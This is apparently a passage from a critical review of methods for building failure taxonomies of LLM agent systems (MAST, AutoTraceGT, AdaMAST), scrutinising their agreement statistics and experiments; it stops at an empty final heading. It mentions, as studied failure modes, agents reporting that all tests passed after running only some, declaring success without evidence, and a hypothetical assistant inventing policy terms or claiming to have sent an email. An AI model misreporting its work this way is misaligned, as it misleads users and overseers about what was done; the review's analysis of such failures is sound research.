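Al Hasan and Biswas showed that people can teach annotators a scheme. Their result leaves open whether annotators can apply the written definitions without a teacher, which matters for a taxonomy that strangers download.

### A language model labels 1,642 transcripts

Six people can't read transcripts of this length in the thousands, so the team built an LLM judge. It gives a transcript and the definitions to OpenAI's model o1, which answers yes or no for each mode. The researchers compared its answers with human labels, first with definitions alone and then with examples added to the prompt:

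| | Accuracy | Share of human labels it found | Share of its labels that were right | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 89% | 62% | 68% | 0.58 |
| Definitions and examples | 94% | 77% | 83% | 0.77 |

The 94% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because most of the boxes are empty. The figures in the second row are consistent only if people marked about 16% of the boxes, or 2.2 modes per transcript, so a judge that answered "no" to everything would be right 84% of the time. Kappa allows for this, and it also shows better than accuracy how much the examples helped. That gain is a good reason for anyone writing a codebook to spend time on examples.

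The judge missed 23% of the labels that people had assigned, and 17% of the labels it did assign were wrong. These errors partly cancel in an overall count, which would be only slightly low because the judge assigned about 93% as many labels as people did (0.77 / 0.83). They may not cancel within a single mode, and an average over 14 modes would hide differences between them. For example, the judge could find nearly all the repeated steps, which are easy to see in the text, but miss most cases of withheld information, which depend on what an agent knew many messages earlier.

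The researchers used this judge to label 1,642 transcripts from seven systems and released them as a dataset. The paper's detailed account describes the 0.79 on unfamiliar systems as agreement between people, though the introduction can give the impression that it is the judge's score. The figure therefore doesn't show how well the judge would label transcripts from another team's system. To find out, that team would have to label a sample by hand and compare its labels with the judge's.

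*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also changes the labeling method, which it openly acknowledges. It gives MAST's categories to a language model with a new prompt that asks for scores. Adding examples to the original prompt raised kappa from 0.58 to 0.77, so there is little reason to expect a different prompt to produce the same labels, and the published agreement figures don't apply to the new one.

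In the later post with IBM, the researchers applied MAST to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, using a benchmark called ITBench. Counting the labels in each run gave them information that a success rate doesn't. Runs by Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.6 failure modes, while runs by GPT-OSS-120B averaged 5.3, apparently because an early slip led to further ones. Each mode's share of the labels wouldn't show this difference, since a mode with 10% of the labels would occur about 0.26 times per run in the first model and 0.53 times in the second.

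The team also separated modes that tend to be fatal to a run from those that aren't. Cemri and colleagues had already found failure modes in runs that completed their task, so a label doesn't always mean something went wrong for the user. On ITBench, not knowing when to stop was typically fatal, while some messy behaviour did no lasting harm. Incorrect verification was nearly universal, and the post advises against letting a model declare its own success without outside evidence, such as a cleared alert.

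### How the taxonomy changed after publication

The paper appeared online in March 2025, and a revised version followed in April. The version for the NeurIPS conference came out later that year. All three have 14 modes and a kappa of 0.88, but much else changed:

| | March 2025 | April 2025 | Conference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | MASFT | MAST | MAST |
| Systems | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Material | over 150 tasks | over 200 tasks | about 150 transcripts to build the taxonomy, 1,642 labelled |
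| First group | Specification and system design failures | Specification issues, 41.8% | System design issues, 44.2% |
| Second group | Inter-agent misalignment | Inter-agent misalignment, 36.9% | Inter-agent misalignment, 32.3% |
| Third group | Task verification and termination | Task verification, 21.3% | Task verification, 23.5% |

Gradient Flow's *Why Your Multi-Agent AI Keeps Failing* describes the three groups in the March version as roughly equal in size. By April the first was almost twice as large as the third. The mix of systems had changed, and by the conference version the number of transcripts and much of the labelling had changed too, so the shift doesn't show that agents had got better at checking their work. The kappa stayed the same because it still referred to the same ten transcripts.

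The new names matter because they change who seems responsible for a failure. "Specification issues" suggests the person who wrote the instructions, whereas "system design issues" suggests the engineers who built the system. The group included *Disobey task specification* under both names, although an agent can disobey a good specification. The third group no longer has "termination" in its title but still includes *Premature termination*.

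*Beyond Individual Intelligence*, from May 2026, still uses the group names from March 2025, so a reader comparing it with a paper that uses the conference version might think they describe different taxonomies. Accounts also differ on how many transcripts the taxonomy is based on. The conference abstract gives 150 for the taxonomy and more than 1,600 for the dataset, but the team's own post with IBM says the taxonomy itself came from "over 1,600 traces", about ten times as many.

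*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) is a more serious case. It proposes a way to organise investigations by language models and uses MAST to categorise failures in its own agents' transcripts. The shares it lists, such as 44.2% for system design and 23.5% for verification, match those of MAST's dataset to the decimal. Different agents would be very unlikely to produce identical figures, so these almost certainly describe MAST's seven systems. Yet the paper adds the two shares together and claims its design eliminates over two-thirds of "observed failures". Supporting that claim would require counting failures in its own system with and without the new design.

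Recording with each label the version of the taxonomy and of the judge that produced it would prevent some of this confusion, because later readers could tell which figures are comparable.

### Trying the fixes

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems. The first, built with the AG2 framework, pairs a student agent with an assistant agent to solve maths problems. In one version, the researchers wrote a clearer prompt with a section on verification. In another, they used a new structure in which one agent reasons through the problem, another writes and runs code, and a third checks the answer. They tested each version on 200 exercises.

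In ChatDev, they rewrote the role descriptions so that agents would respect the hierarchy. They also tried replacing the fixed sequence of steps with a loop, so that work could go back for correction. The tests were a set of requests for small programs, ProgramDev, and a standard set of short coding problems, HumanEval. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version solved:

| | Original | Better prompts | New structure |
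|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, maths | 84.75 | 89.75 | 85.50 |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, maths | 84.25 | 89.00 | 88.83 |
| ChatDev, ProgramDev | 25.0 | 34.4 | 40.6 |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 |

The largest gain is 15.6 percentage points, for ChatDev with the new structure on ProgramDev. The ProgramDev percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 tasks, so the gain may be five programs. If the two sets of results were independent, a difference that large could easily arise by chance. The same change added 1.9 points on HumanEval. With GPT-4, the new structure for the maths agents made no statistically significant difference, though the better prompt helped.

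Cemri and colleagues conclude from the modest gains that simple fixes aren't enough and that multi-agent systems need deeper redesign. That may be right, but the gains could also be modest because the underlying models weren't good enough at the tasks, or because these particular fixes were poor. ChatDev still failed more than half of the ProgramDev tasks after both kinds of change.

The taxonomy's contribution is also hard to judge. An experienced engineer might suggest a verification step after reading two or three transcripts, or without reading any. The study compares the repaired systems only with the originals, not with systems repaired by someone who hadn't seen MAST. Each fix also changed several things at once, so a higher score doesn't show which failure mode the fix reduced.

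The judge can help with that last problem. The team ran it on transcripts from before and after each change and compared how often each failure mode occurred, which a success rate doesn't measure. If *No or incomplete verification* became rarer after the team added a verifier and other modes stayed about the same, that would support the intended explanation. The comparison needs enough transcripts to outweigh the judge's errors, and someone should read a sample of the new transcripts by hand, since a redesigned system may fail in ways that none of the 14 definitions describes.

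## AutoTraceGT: language models do the coding

MAST's six experts read the transcripts and built the categories themselves, and a language model only applied the finished taxonomy. In Lu and colleagues' pipeline, AutoTraceGT, language models do the open coding and grouping as well, and a numerical rule determines when to stop. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, each codebook cost between $0.74 and $1.91. The most expensive one drew on about 180 transcripts from software-engineering agents, so it cost about a cent per transcript. Lu and colleagues estimate that human coding costs $3.33 per transcript, assuming eight minutes of work at $25 an hour.

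### From transcript to codebook

The same language model plays every role, with a different prompt for each. The work proceeds in rounds of 30 randomly chosen transcripts:

1. The open coder reads each transcript in chunks of up to 50 messages and carries a short memo from one chunk to the next. For each episode it writes a code of two to five words, records the step numbers and copies a short quotation as evidence.
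2. The axial coder groups the round's codes into categories. Each category has a definition, a list of its codes and a note on whether it occurs in successful runs, failed runs or both. Codes that fit nowhere go on a separate list of "underdeveloped" ones.
3. The manager compares each new category with the running codebook. It can add the category, merge it into an existing one, split a category or flag it, and it logs a reason each time.
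4. The rounds end once additions make up less than 20% of the manager's actions in two consecutive rounds.

A final step does the theoretical coding and writes an account of why runs fail.

The open-coding prompt rules out some of the labels that cause trouble when people write them. It bans "hallucination", "model", "agent" and other technical terms, and the coding model must rewrite any code it could have written before reading the transcript. Codes should also describe kinds of behaviour instead of actions. If a system repeats a failed approach, the coding model should write "persists without adjusting strategy" instead of "retries failed action", which is too literal.

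This abstraction makes it easier to group codes from different tasks, but it can remove details an engineer needs. For the travel assistant, "no retry after timeout" might become "abandons failed search", which omits the timeout. An engineer can still recover that detail from the quotation and step numbers.

### What the falling rate of additions proves

The paper's main text applies the stopping rule to the number of new categories, but the appendix applies it to their share of the manager's actions. The rule must use the share, because the threshold is 0.2 and a count below that would be zero. If the manager handles 15 proposals in a round and adds two of them, the share is 13%, which is low enough to stop. A "saturated" codebook may therefore still be gaining two categories per round.

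Across 12 runs on the software-engineering transcripts, the final share had a median of 5.6% and a maximum of 16.7%. When Lu and colleagues lowered the threshold to 10%, GPT-4.1-mini needed seven more batches on average, or about 210 more transcripts.

The manager also has a merge-first policy: it merges a proposal whenever a compatible category exists. The first round starts with no categories, but later rounds have many, some with definitions the manager has widened, so the number of new categories would tend to fall even if the transcripts kept showing new behaviour.

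The category "edit application errors" grew from nine examples to 84 over ten versions of the codebook, according to its log. It first covered edits that the system rejected or that immediately broke the code. The manager then widened the definition twice and merged in ten other proposals, including speculative edits and duplicate insertions. Under a prompt used elsewhere in the pipeline to compare categories, two failures are different if a fix for one wouldn't address the other. Some of these merges might not pass that test, since an indentation error and an edit to the wrong file probably need different fixes.

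Lu and colleagues tested the policy's effect by rerunning the later stages with a prompt that favoured neither adding nor merging. The average share of additions hardly changed, from 12.5% to 12.9%, which is decent evidence that the instruction doesn't cause most of the decline. But the codebook grew from 20 categories to 26, perhaps partly because they had also switched off early stopping. This was one rerun with one model on one dataset, and a team can't tell from a low rate of additions whether 20 or 26 categories is better.

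The curve flattens as the manager classifies fewer and fewer proposals as new, but it can't reveal failures that the open coder never labels. De Paoli and Mathis (2024), in *Reflections on Inductive Thematic Saturation as a potential metric*, had proposed a similar measure that compares how fast the lists of all codes and of unique codes grow as a language model works through the material. Chen and colleagues object that a model that misses a code in one interview may also miss it in the next, and that some models may systematically overlook certain things. The curve would also flatten for a model with either problem.

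(Another of the paper's charts shows the codebook's similarity to its final version rising to 1. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, this happens by construction.)

### Whether separate runs agree

To test stability, Lu and colleagues used four models on transcripts from customer service, web browsing and software engineering. They ran each of the 12 combinations of model and domain three times, on different transcripts each time, and compared the embeddings of the resulting codebooks. Codebooks from the same combination had an average embedding similarity of 0.923.

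That score indicates less similarity than it seems to, because even codebooks from different combinations typically scored 0.791. The repeated runs were only about 63% of the way from that baseline to 1. They were still clearly more alike than chance would explain, since all 12 averages exceeded 0.901, a level that only 5% of the 594 pairs from different combinations passed.

This kind of similarity is also a poor guide to whether two codebooks would give the same counts. For a related test, the appendix describes the measure as a comparison of centroids, which are averages of the embeddings in each codebook. The codebook with 26 categories scored 0.957 against the original with 20, higher than two ordinary repeat runs, even though anyone counting failures would notice the six extra categories.

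In a second test, Lu and colleagues kept the transcripts fixed and changed the model. For every dataset, codebooks that different models wrote from the same transcripts covered each other better than codebooks from different datasets, even when one model wrote all of the codebooks from different datasets. Shuffling the dataset labels 1,000 times gave p < 0.001 for each dataset. The categories therefore reflect something in the transcripts, not just a model's stock ideas about how agents fail.

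However, all four models came from OpenAI, so they may share blind spots. Lu and colleagues also tried Google's Gemini 3 Flash on the software-engineering data, where its codebooks had a median of 11 categories. They report no similarity score for these codebooks and caution that one model on one dataset can't establish that the method works across model families. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), a framework for auditing categories written by language models, advises caution about relying on a single model when models disagree. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) points out that even high agreement doesn't guarantee that the categories are faithful to human judgement.

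### Comparison with human taxonomies

In earlier work, experts had built failure taxonomies for three benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks), GAIA (questions for a general assistant that can use the web), and WebShop (purchases on a simulated shopping site). They had also explained what went wrong in each transcript. Lu and colleagues ran AutoTraceGT with GPT-5-mini on the same transcripts, and GPT-5 judged which of the resulting categories and explanations matched the experts'. For comparison, GPT-5-mini also wrote a codebook in a single pass over as many transcripts as it could take in at once.

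| | ALFWorld | GAIA | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human categories | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| AutoTraceGT categories | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| Recall | 75.0% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
| Precision | 60.0% | 63.2% | 88.9% |
| Human explanations matched | 82.4% | 58.0% | 87.9% |
| Single pass: recall | 60.0% | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| Single pass: precision | 70.0% | 41.7% | 70.0% |
| Single pass: explanations matched | 60.8% | 46.0% | 78.8% |

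Recall is normally the share of human categories that at least one machine category matches, and precision is the share of machine categories that match a human one. *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer* (2026), a study of another coding pipeline, defines both this way, though it calls precision "match rate". AutoTraceGT's figures don't fit these definitions. With 15 human categories on ALFWorld, recall could be 73.3% or 80.0%, but not the reported 75.0%. The GAIA figure fits 14 out of 19 and the WebShop figure fits 10 out of 11, but the paper lists 11 human categories for GAIA and 10 for WebShop.

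The appendix doesn't resolve this, because it refers back to the main text, which never states what the percentages count. The single-pass recall on GAIA does fit the listed number, at 6 out of 11, so the two methods may have had different denominators. The number of transcripts is also unclear, because the main text gives about 500 per benchmark while the appendix lists 100, 50 and 50. AutoTraceGT probably recovers more than a single pass, since it leads on recall and matched explanations on all three benchmarks, but it's hard to say how much more. It also read more of the data, so the gain may not come from working in rounds.

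For a team that wants to count failures, the share of expert explanations that match a category matters more than recall. On GAIA, the codebook had no category for 42% of the experts' explanations, so those failures would end up in "Other". Recall can be much higher than the share of matched explanations because it weights rare and common categories equally.

The results also depend on how the judge, GPT-5, classifies matches. Two graduate students independently labelled 100 pairs of categories, half of which GPT-5 had classified as matches. Kappa was 0.74 between the students, and 0.66 and 0.76 between each student and GPT-5. The students rejected only 4 and 3 of GPT-5's 50 matches, but they accepted 13 and 9 of the 50 pairs it had rejected.

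That difference could have a large effect on recall. On ALFWorld, each human category is compared with 20 candidates. If people accepted even 18% of rejected pairs, as the stricter student did, and the pairs were independent, an unmatched category would have a 98% chance of gaining a match (1 − 0.82²⁰). Recall would then be close to 100%. The sampled pairs may not be typical, but a team could raise or lower its recall considerably just by changing how it defines a match.

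### New category or finer division

The same students reviewed 17 AutoTraceGT categories that had no human counterpart. They judged all of them to be real behaviours and agreed that 14 were related to failure. This is some evidence that the pipeline doesn't invent patterns, although the students relied partly on the pipeline's own definitions and memos. They also didn't assess whether the categories were new.

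One of the new categories on GAIA is "signaled-but-unrealized shifts", in which an agent announces a change of plan, then carries on as before. The human taxonomy assigned each failure to a single module of the agent, such as planning, so it had no good place for a failure between planning and acting. The category is a worthwhile addition to that taxonomy because improving an agent's plans won't help if the agent doesn't follow them.

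But people had already described the broader behaviour in MAST's *Reasoning-action mismatch*. Compared with MAST, the GAIA category is a finer division.

*The AI Co-Ethnographer* (2025), which compares sets of codes from interviews, distinguishes codes that match, contain others, partly overlap or have no counterpart. A yes-or-no judge can't make these distinctions. Under this scheme, the announced change of plan has no counterpart in the GAIA taxonomy but falls under a broader category in MAST. Similarly, WebShop's category for agents that alternate between paging and starting over falls under the experts' "inefficient plan".

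AutoTraceGT's judge counts the WebShop category as unmatched because it is prompted to reject a match when one side is a broad umbrella category. This rule makes sense if the aim is to expose vague human categories, but it also makes some finer divisions look like discoveries. A finer division can still be more useful if it leads to a different repair, but comparing category names doesn't test that.

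### Comparing open codes without a correct answer

Using a human taxonomy as the answer key has an obvious drawback. If a coder finds something real that the humans missed, its precision falls. Chen and colleagues avoid this by merging the codes of all coders, human and machine, into one list and measuring each coder against it with four metrics:

- Coverage is the share of the merged list that a coder found, with more weight on codes that several coders found.
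- Overlap is calculated in the same way, but without the coder's own contribution to the weights. It shows how much of the others' work the coder also found.
- Novelty is the coder's share of the codes that only one coder found.
- Divergence is the distance between the coder's distribution of codes and everyone else's. It is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common.

All four depend on which codes count as the same. Suppose two people code the travel assistant's transcripts. Coder A writes "made up refund policy", "no retry after timeout" and "claimed to have sent email". Coder B writes "invented cancellation terms", "no retry after timeout" and "misread refund policy".

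A careful merge combines the two labels for invented terms and leaves four codes. A program that merges only identical labels leaves five. One that merges everything about refund terms leaves three, because it treats misreading a policy as the same failure as inventing one. A simplified version of the metrics gives:

| | Merged too little | Merged correctly | Merged too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes in the merged list | 5 | 4 | 3 |
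| Coverage (A, B) | 67%, 67% | 83%, 83% | 100%, 80% |
| Overlap (A, B) | 33%, 33% | 67%, 67% | 100%, 67% |
| Novelty (A, B) | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 100%, 0% |
| Divergence | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

In the correct merge, for example, both coders found two of the codes, so each of those has a weight of 2. The other two codes each have a weight of 1. Coder A found codes with a total weight of 5 out of 6, or 83%.

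Too little merging makes the coders seem to have noticed mostly different things, while too much makes them look more alike than they are and gives B no credit for noticing that the assistant sometimes misreads a policy. A team that chose its merging threshold to maximise agreement would pick the last column, which merges too much.

Real models also differ in how much they merge. When Chen and colleagues tried four models for the merging, three gave similar results, but Gemini 2.5 Pro merged more. With Gemini, coverage and overlap rose by about 4 to 6%, and divergence fell by 4%. Whether human researchers would prefer its deeper merging is still an open question.

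### Setting the threshold

The merging algorithm converts each code's label and definition into an embedding and measures the distance between codes. It always merges codes closer than a lower threshold and never merges codes farther apart than an upper one. Chen and colleagues set each threshold by looking at ten pairs of codes just below it. The codes in each pair had to mean the same thing at the lower threshold and be at least similar at the upper one. Any team could do this check in a few minutes.

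The upper threshold has a large effect on the number of codes. On a small test set of chat messages, merging identical labels left 1,509 codes, and merging similar labels left 1,455. Adding definitions reduced the list to about 1,398, and allowing looser merges reduced it to about 857. The five highest-ranked coders stayed in the same order throughout. So the method is fairly dependable for comparing coders, but a claim like "we found 857 kinds of behaviour" means little unless the threshold is reported too.

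The first version of the paper describes another problem with codes between the two thresholds. "Soliciting feedback" and "integrating feedback" are far enough apart to stay separate, but if a third coder contributes "user feedback", which is close to both, a simple algorithm merges all three. One vague label can therefore erase a distinction that two careful coders made. Similarly, the label "hallucination" could merge invented refund terms with false claims of having sent an email.

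To prevent this, Chen and colleagues make merging harder when the combined code would be unusually large or when the codes apply to different examples. The printed formula for the second penalty uses the share of examples the codes have in common, which would do the opposite, so implementers should follow the description. The second penalty suits coders who read the same material. Red-teamers who describe only their own conversations never share examples, so it would apply to every pair of their codes, including true synonyms.

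Chen and colleagues also tested whether the metrics can detect bad coding. When they told one of their machine coders to write an excessive number of codes, its coverage and novelty rose, so a high score on either may only reflect volume. When they gave the same coder an irrelevant conversation, it still reached 35.6% coverage, partly because its own codes were in the merged list, but its overlap was only 15.6%. Its divergence was 75.7%, compared with 64.9% for the real conversation. High divergence can also come from a coder with an unusual and valuable perspective, so it is a reason to read the codes before discarding any. If every coder misses a failure, the merged list won't contain it and none of the metrics will change.

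The names of such metrics don't have standard meanings. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, coverage is the share of items that receive any code, including the residual one. In *LOGOS* (2025), another automated version of grounded theory, coverage is a language model's rating of how well the codes capture an item. *LOGOS* also has a score that penalises similar codes, which discourages redundancy but could reward merging codes too much.

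### Five models as coders

The OPPO AI Agent Team took another approach to redundant codes in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), a study of agents that search the web and write long reports. The team used five language models from different companies as open coders, hoping models with different biases would identify different failures. The team also gave the models sample concepts from earlier studies, including MAST, so any resemblance between their codes and MAST doesn't independently confirm MAST.

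Each coder tried to match a new concept to its existing list before adding it. The team then looked for pairs of concepts with an embedding similarity of at least 0.6 and had a language model merge those that belonged together, so two concepts with similar wording could remain separate. The team repeated this within each coder's list, across the five lists and across two groups of material, which left 51 concepts.

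Three human experts then annotated samples of 24 to 54 runs over three rounds, with about five hours of discussion after each, and the team arrived at 14 categories. To check for saturation, the researchers coded 36 runs from two agents they hadn't used before and found no new category. A failure that occurs in 2% of runs would be missing from almost half of samples that size.

The team also discarded concepts below a minimum frequency. This removes typing errors and one-off misreadings, but it would also remove "Another Lisbon", or a severe failure that only one of the five models detected. AutoTraceGT keeps such codes on its underdeveloped list, and Chen and colleagues' novelty metric would identify them. Someone could read the few transcripts behind each code before deciding whether to drop it.

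## AdaMAST: testing whether a taxonomy improves decisions

Agreement alone doesn't make a taxonomy useful. In July 2026, Mert Cemri, who led the MAST study, and several of his MAST coauthors tested usefulness directly in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*. Their program, AdaMAST, uses language models to write a failure taxonomy for one agent system from that system's transcripts. Other programs then use the taxonomy to redesign the agent, check its work during a run or pick the best of several attempts. If named categories help, these programs should do better with AdaMAST's taxonomy than with a bare score, a free-text critique or MAST's general list.

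In an earlier post, from November 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) wrote that feedback based on MAST improved agents by up to 53%. That figure is the best case, and a reader would need a controlled comparison to tell how much a different kind of feedback would have helped.

### Sorting failures by where the remedy lies

The team fixed three axes in advance and left the categories within them to the language models. Each axis corresponds to a place where someone could intervene. The examples here are for the travel assistant:

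| Axis | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Repair the software around the agents | Nothing retries a lookup that timed out |
| Role | Change what one agent, or one phase of the work, is responsible for | The checking step approves a cancellation without seeing the policy |
| Domain | Supply knowledge about the task | The assistant doesn't know that some room rates are never refundable |

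The role axis can be empty. AdaMAST produced 5 system, 13 role and 7 domain categories for a group of agents that solve programming problems. For a simpler system that answers maths questions from the TheoremQA benchmark, it produced 4 system, 0 role and 9 domain categories.

A team can use this arrangement to decide who should act, but putting a failure on an axis is a guess about what would fix it. When the travel assistant invents refund terms after a timeout, an engineer could add a retry, tell the assistant to say it doesn't know, or put the hotel's policy in its instructions. Any of the three might work, and each belongs to a different axis.

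AdaMAST's own lists show the difficulty of separating domain categories from system categories. *Premature reasoning truncation*, in which an agent stops halfway through a derivation, is a domain category for TheoremQA, although more mathematical knowledge wouldn't obviously make the agent continue. *Premature termination* is a system category for a set of command-line tasks.

Longer lists didn't clearly help either. AdaMAST produced 13 categories from 5 TheoremQA transcripts, 17 from 10, 16 from 20 and 21 from 40. Agents that the team improved with these lists solved 18, 18, 15 and 17 of 30 problems, respectively.

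### The acceptance gate

A draft taxonomy has to pass an acceptance gate before any other program uses it. Four language models independently look for failures in five transcripts held back for this purpose. They keep the failures that at least two of them found, assign each to an axis and then to a category, and discuss disagreements over the category for up to two rounds.

The draft passes if the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of models reaches 0.75 and coverage reaches 0.70. Coverage appears to mean the share of failures that fit some category, so a draft could pass even if 30% of them fit none. If the draft fails, the models merge, add or relabel categories and try again, for at most five rounds of five transcripts each.

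The gate's main limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that it "does not certify that its codes are correct" ("codes" means categories). It is also a weaker check of consistency than a kappa of 0.75 suggests, because the kappa is for broad failure areas. Four models could agree that a failure is system-level while disagreeing about which system category it belongs to. If the team calculates kappa after the discussion, some of the agreement comes from persuasion, as with MAST's experts.

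Repeated attempts also make a draft more likely to pass. Suppose a mediocre draft has a 20% chance of passing on any five transcripts, and the edits don't improve it. Its chance of passing at least once in five rounds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A team that copies the gate could reduce this risk by testing the final version once more on fresh transcripts.

### Agreement with experts on TRAIL

To check correctness, the team compared the models' labels with those of human experts in an existing dataset, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). Four annotators with software engineering experience had used a hand-made taxonomy to mark 841 errors in 148 agent transcripts. Reviewers later changed the labels on about 5% of the steps they checked. Deshpande and colleagues interpret this as high agreement, but the reviewers started from existing labels instead of rating the steps independently,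 and about 70% of the steps contained no error to disagree about.

AdaMAST used 117 of these transcripts in two settings. In the first, the matched panel, four models labelled the transcripts with the same prompts, once with TRAIL's 20 hand-made categories and once with AdaMAST's 29. Kappa with the experts was 0.516 for TRAIL's categories and 0.682 for AdaMAST's. In the second, the models used only AdaMAST's categories, had to cite evidence for each label, and discussed their answers once, and kappa was 0.725.

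Only the first setting compares taxonomies, because the second also changes the procedure. The two main figures use different voting rules as well. For 0.682, one model was enough to assign a label, while for 0.725, two had to agree:

| AdaMAST's categories | One model is enough | Two must agree | Three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched panel | 0.682 | 0.500 | 0.307 |
| With evidence and discussion | 0.761 | 0.725 | 0.645 |

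The matched panel's kappa falls to 0.500 under the rule the team used for the fuller procedure. The team doesn't report figures for the hand-made categories under that rule, so it's unclear whether AdaMAST's categories would still score higher.

All these values measure agreement on three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system execution. For TRAIL's 20 categories, kappa is only about 0.34. The models can usually identify a reasoning failure, but they are much less reliable on whether the agent misread a tool's output or misunderstood the problem, which an engineer would need to know.

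Models match the experts better with AdaMAST's categories, even though the experts never used them. This may be because AdaMAST's categories are narrower. The experts' "Tool Output Misinterpretation" corresponds to six of them, including misreading an image and copying the wrong piece of text. A model may recognise a misread image more easily than misinterpretation in general.

### What an overlap of 0.14 means

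The researchers argue that each system needs its own taxonomy because the lists for six domains had little in common. They measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of categories that two lists share by the number of different categories in both lists together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The mean over all pairs of domains was 0.14. The researchers write that the taxonomies share only 14% of their codes, but this measure divides the number of shared codes by the number of distinct codes across both taxonomies. Two taxonomies of 20 codes each, with 5 in common, would also score 0.14 (5/35), even though each shares a quarter of its codes with the other.

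The result depends on how the team decided that two categories were the same, which the paper doesn't explain for the full lists. Comparing names would miss synonyms. For instance, *Premature reasoning truncation* and *Premature termination* may be the same failure in two domains. If three more pairs in the example were synonyms, the index would rise to 8/32, or 0.25.

The mean rose further, to 0.50, when the team matched the lists more broadly by mapping them onto a fixed set of general failures, such as looping and running out of context.

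The team also published overlaps for the system categories alone, and some of these are impossible if each category counts separately. DROP, a set of questions about text passages, has 4 system categories and the command-line tasks have 10, so the overlap index for the two can't exceed 0.4, but the paper gives 0.63. The team must have grouped the categories first or compared different versions of the lists.

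The low overlap of 0.14 could also follow from the three axes, since AdaMAST is supposed to write role and domain categories that are specific to one system. Based on the list sizes in the paper, the mean index would be 0.137 if each pair of domains shared as many system categories as possible and nothing else. The reported overlap is therefore compatible with complete agreement on system failures. It also doesn't show whether the domain categories describe different failures or the same ones in different words.

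Running AdaMAST twice on different transcripts from the same system would give a useful baseline. If the two resulting lists also had an overlap of 0.2 or 0.3, much of the apparent difference between domains would come from unstable naming.

### Redesigning agents

Testing whether a taxonomy is useful avoids the naming problem, because a category can help a program whatever it is called. In the first test, a search program repeatedly rewrote an agent system's code and kept versions that scored well. A language model proposed each change based on either a free-text critique of the failed runs or a diagnosis that listed AdaMAST's categories with quoted evidence.

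| Benchmark | Problems | Searches per method | Free-text critique | AdaMAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-CS (programming) | 132 | 1 | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| OlympiadBench (mostly maths) | 655 | 1 | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (science and technology) | 40 | 2 | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| TheoremQA (maths) | 30 | 4 | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| DROP (questions about text) | 30 | 5 | 88.2% | 91.7% |

AdaMAST leads on all five benchmarks, but most of the gaps are small when counted in problems. On MMLU-Pro, the difference is three problems. On Frontier-CS, the difference could be due to chance if each problem were scored only as solved or unsolved.

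OlympiadBench has enough problems to be more informative. The agent produced with AdaMAST's feedback solved 602 problems, and the one produced with free-text feedback solved 576. If the two results were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. A third search, using MAST's general list, produced an agent that solved 586. AdaMAST's 16-problem lead over that agent is not statistically significant by the same calculation (p ≈ 0.13).

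Even the lead over free text on OlympiadBench comes from one search per method. On TheoremQA, results from searches with the same free-text feedback varied by about 6 percentage points, so repeating the OlympiadBench searches could change the gap considerably.

The repeated searches on TheoremQA and DROP are better evidence for AdaMAST. It did better in eight of the nine pairs and tied in the other. If neither method were better, there would be a 1 in 128 chance that all eight untied pairs favoured the same method. But the pairs reuse the same 30 problems for each benchmark, so they don't show how far the advantage extends to new problems.

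These comparisons change the content of the feedback as well as its form. In another experiment on TheoremQA, the researchers kept the diagnosis the same but presented it as named categories, a prose summary or raw transcript excerpts. The agents averaged 56.7%, 61.1% and 56.7% over three searches. These differences are within the noise, and the researchers conclude that the benefit doesn't come from the categorical format of a single prompt. They argue that it comes from analysing the transcripts once and reusing the result.

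The evidence for the three axes is also inconclusive. The main comparisons change both the categories and their arrangement, so they can't show whether the same categories would work worse as a flat list.

### Checking work during a run

In the second test, agents fixed software bugs from SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 tasks. SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model edit and run code, paused at three points to review its recent work. Depending on the version, it wrote a free-text reflection, looked for MAST's failure modes or looked for AdaMAST's. The team ran a similar test with Anthropic's Claude Code, repeating each of the 50 tasks three times:

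| Feedback | SWE-agent, tasks solved | Claude Code, runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 25 of 50 (50%) | 96 of 150 (64.0%) |
| Free-text reflection | 30 of 50 (60%) | not tested |
| MAST | 34 of 50 (68%) | 101 of 150 (67.3%) |
| AdaMAST | 35 of 50 (70%) | 106 of 150 (70.7%) |

On SWE-agent, AdaMAST beat MAST by one task, which is no evidence that a tailored taxonomy is better. Its five-task lead over free text isn't conclusive either. Even if AdaMAST solved every task that free text did and five more, an exact test for paired results would give p = 0.06. The ten-task gain over no added feedback is probably real, though the strength of the evidence depends on how many tasks only the original agent solved.

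With Claude Code, AdaMAST's leads over MAST and over no added feedback could both be due to chance. The researchers say AdaMAST helped the agent reliably solve tasks it had solved only occasionally. But the number of tasks the agent solved in all three runs rose only from 27 to 28.

They also suggest that the Claude Code gain is specific to AdaMAST's categories, because some verification failures became rarer. Their counts from the first run of the 50 tasks don't support this well. Cases in which the agent ignored import or syntax errors fell from 4 to 1 with both AdaMAST and MAST. The most common failure, running only some of the tests and reporting that everything passed, rose from 21 cases to 23 with AdaMAST. Across all of AdaMAST's categories, there were 51 failures without added feedback, 48 with AdaMAST and 36 with MAST.

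The team also tested the method outside software, on 133 questions about documents. An agent that checked its work against a taxonomy answered 69 correctly, while an agent with the same checks but no taxonomy answered 59. Twenty questions were correct only with the taxonomy and ten only without it, which gives p ≈ 0.10.

### Choosing among five attempts

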